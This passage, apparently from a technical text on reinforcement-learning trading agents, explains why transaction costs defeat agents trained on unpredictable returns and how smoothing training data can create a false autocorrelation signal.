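| The agent trades too often | No-trade band or a separate gate | Can keep an inactive agent inactive |

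These remedies work only if the signal is strong enough to cover the cost of trading. If returns are unpredictable, every position earns zero on average before costs. At c = 2 bp, buying and later selling then loses 4 bp on average, whether the agent holds the position for one step or ten. Calculating the reward for every position only helps the agent learn sooner that none is worth the cost of trading. An agent that trains without trading costs can find only patterns due to chance.

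Smoothing the training data can even create a false signal. If a designer smooths completely random returns over a five-step window with Koh and colleagues' formula, each smoothed return has a correlation of two thirds with the next. An agent could profit from this pattern while training on the smoothed data, but would then have to unlearn it on real prices.
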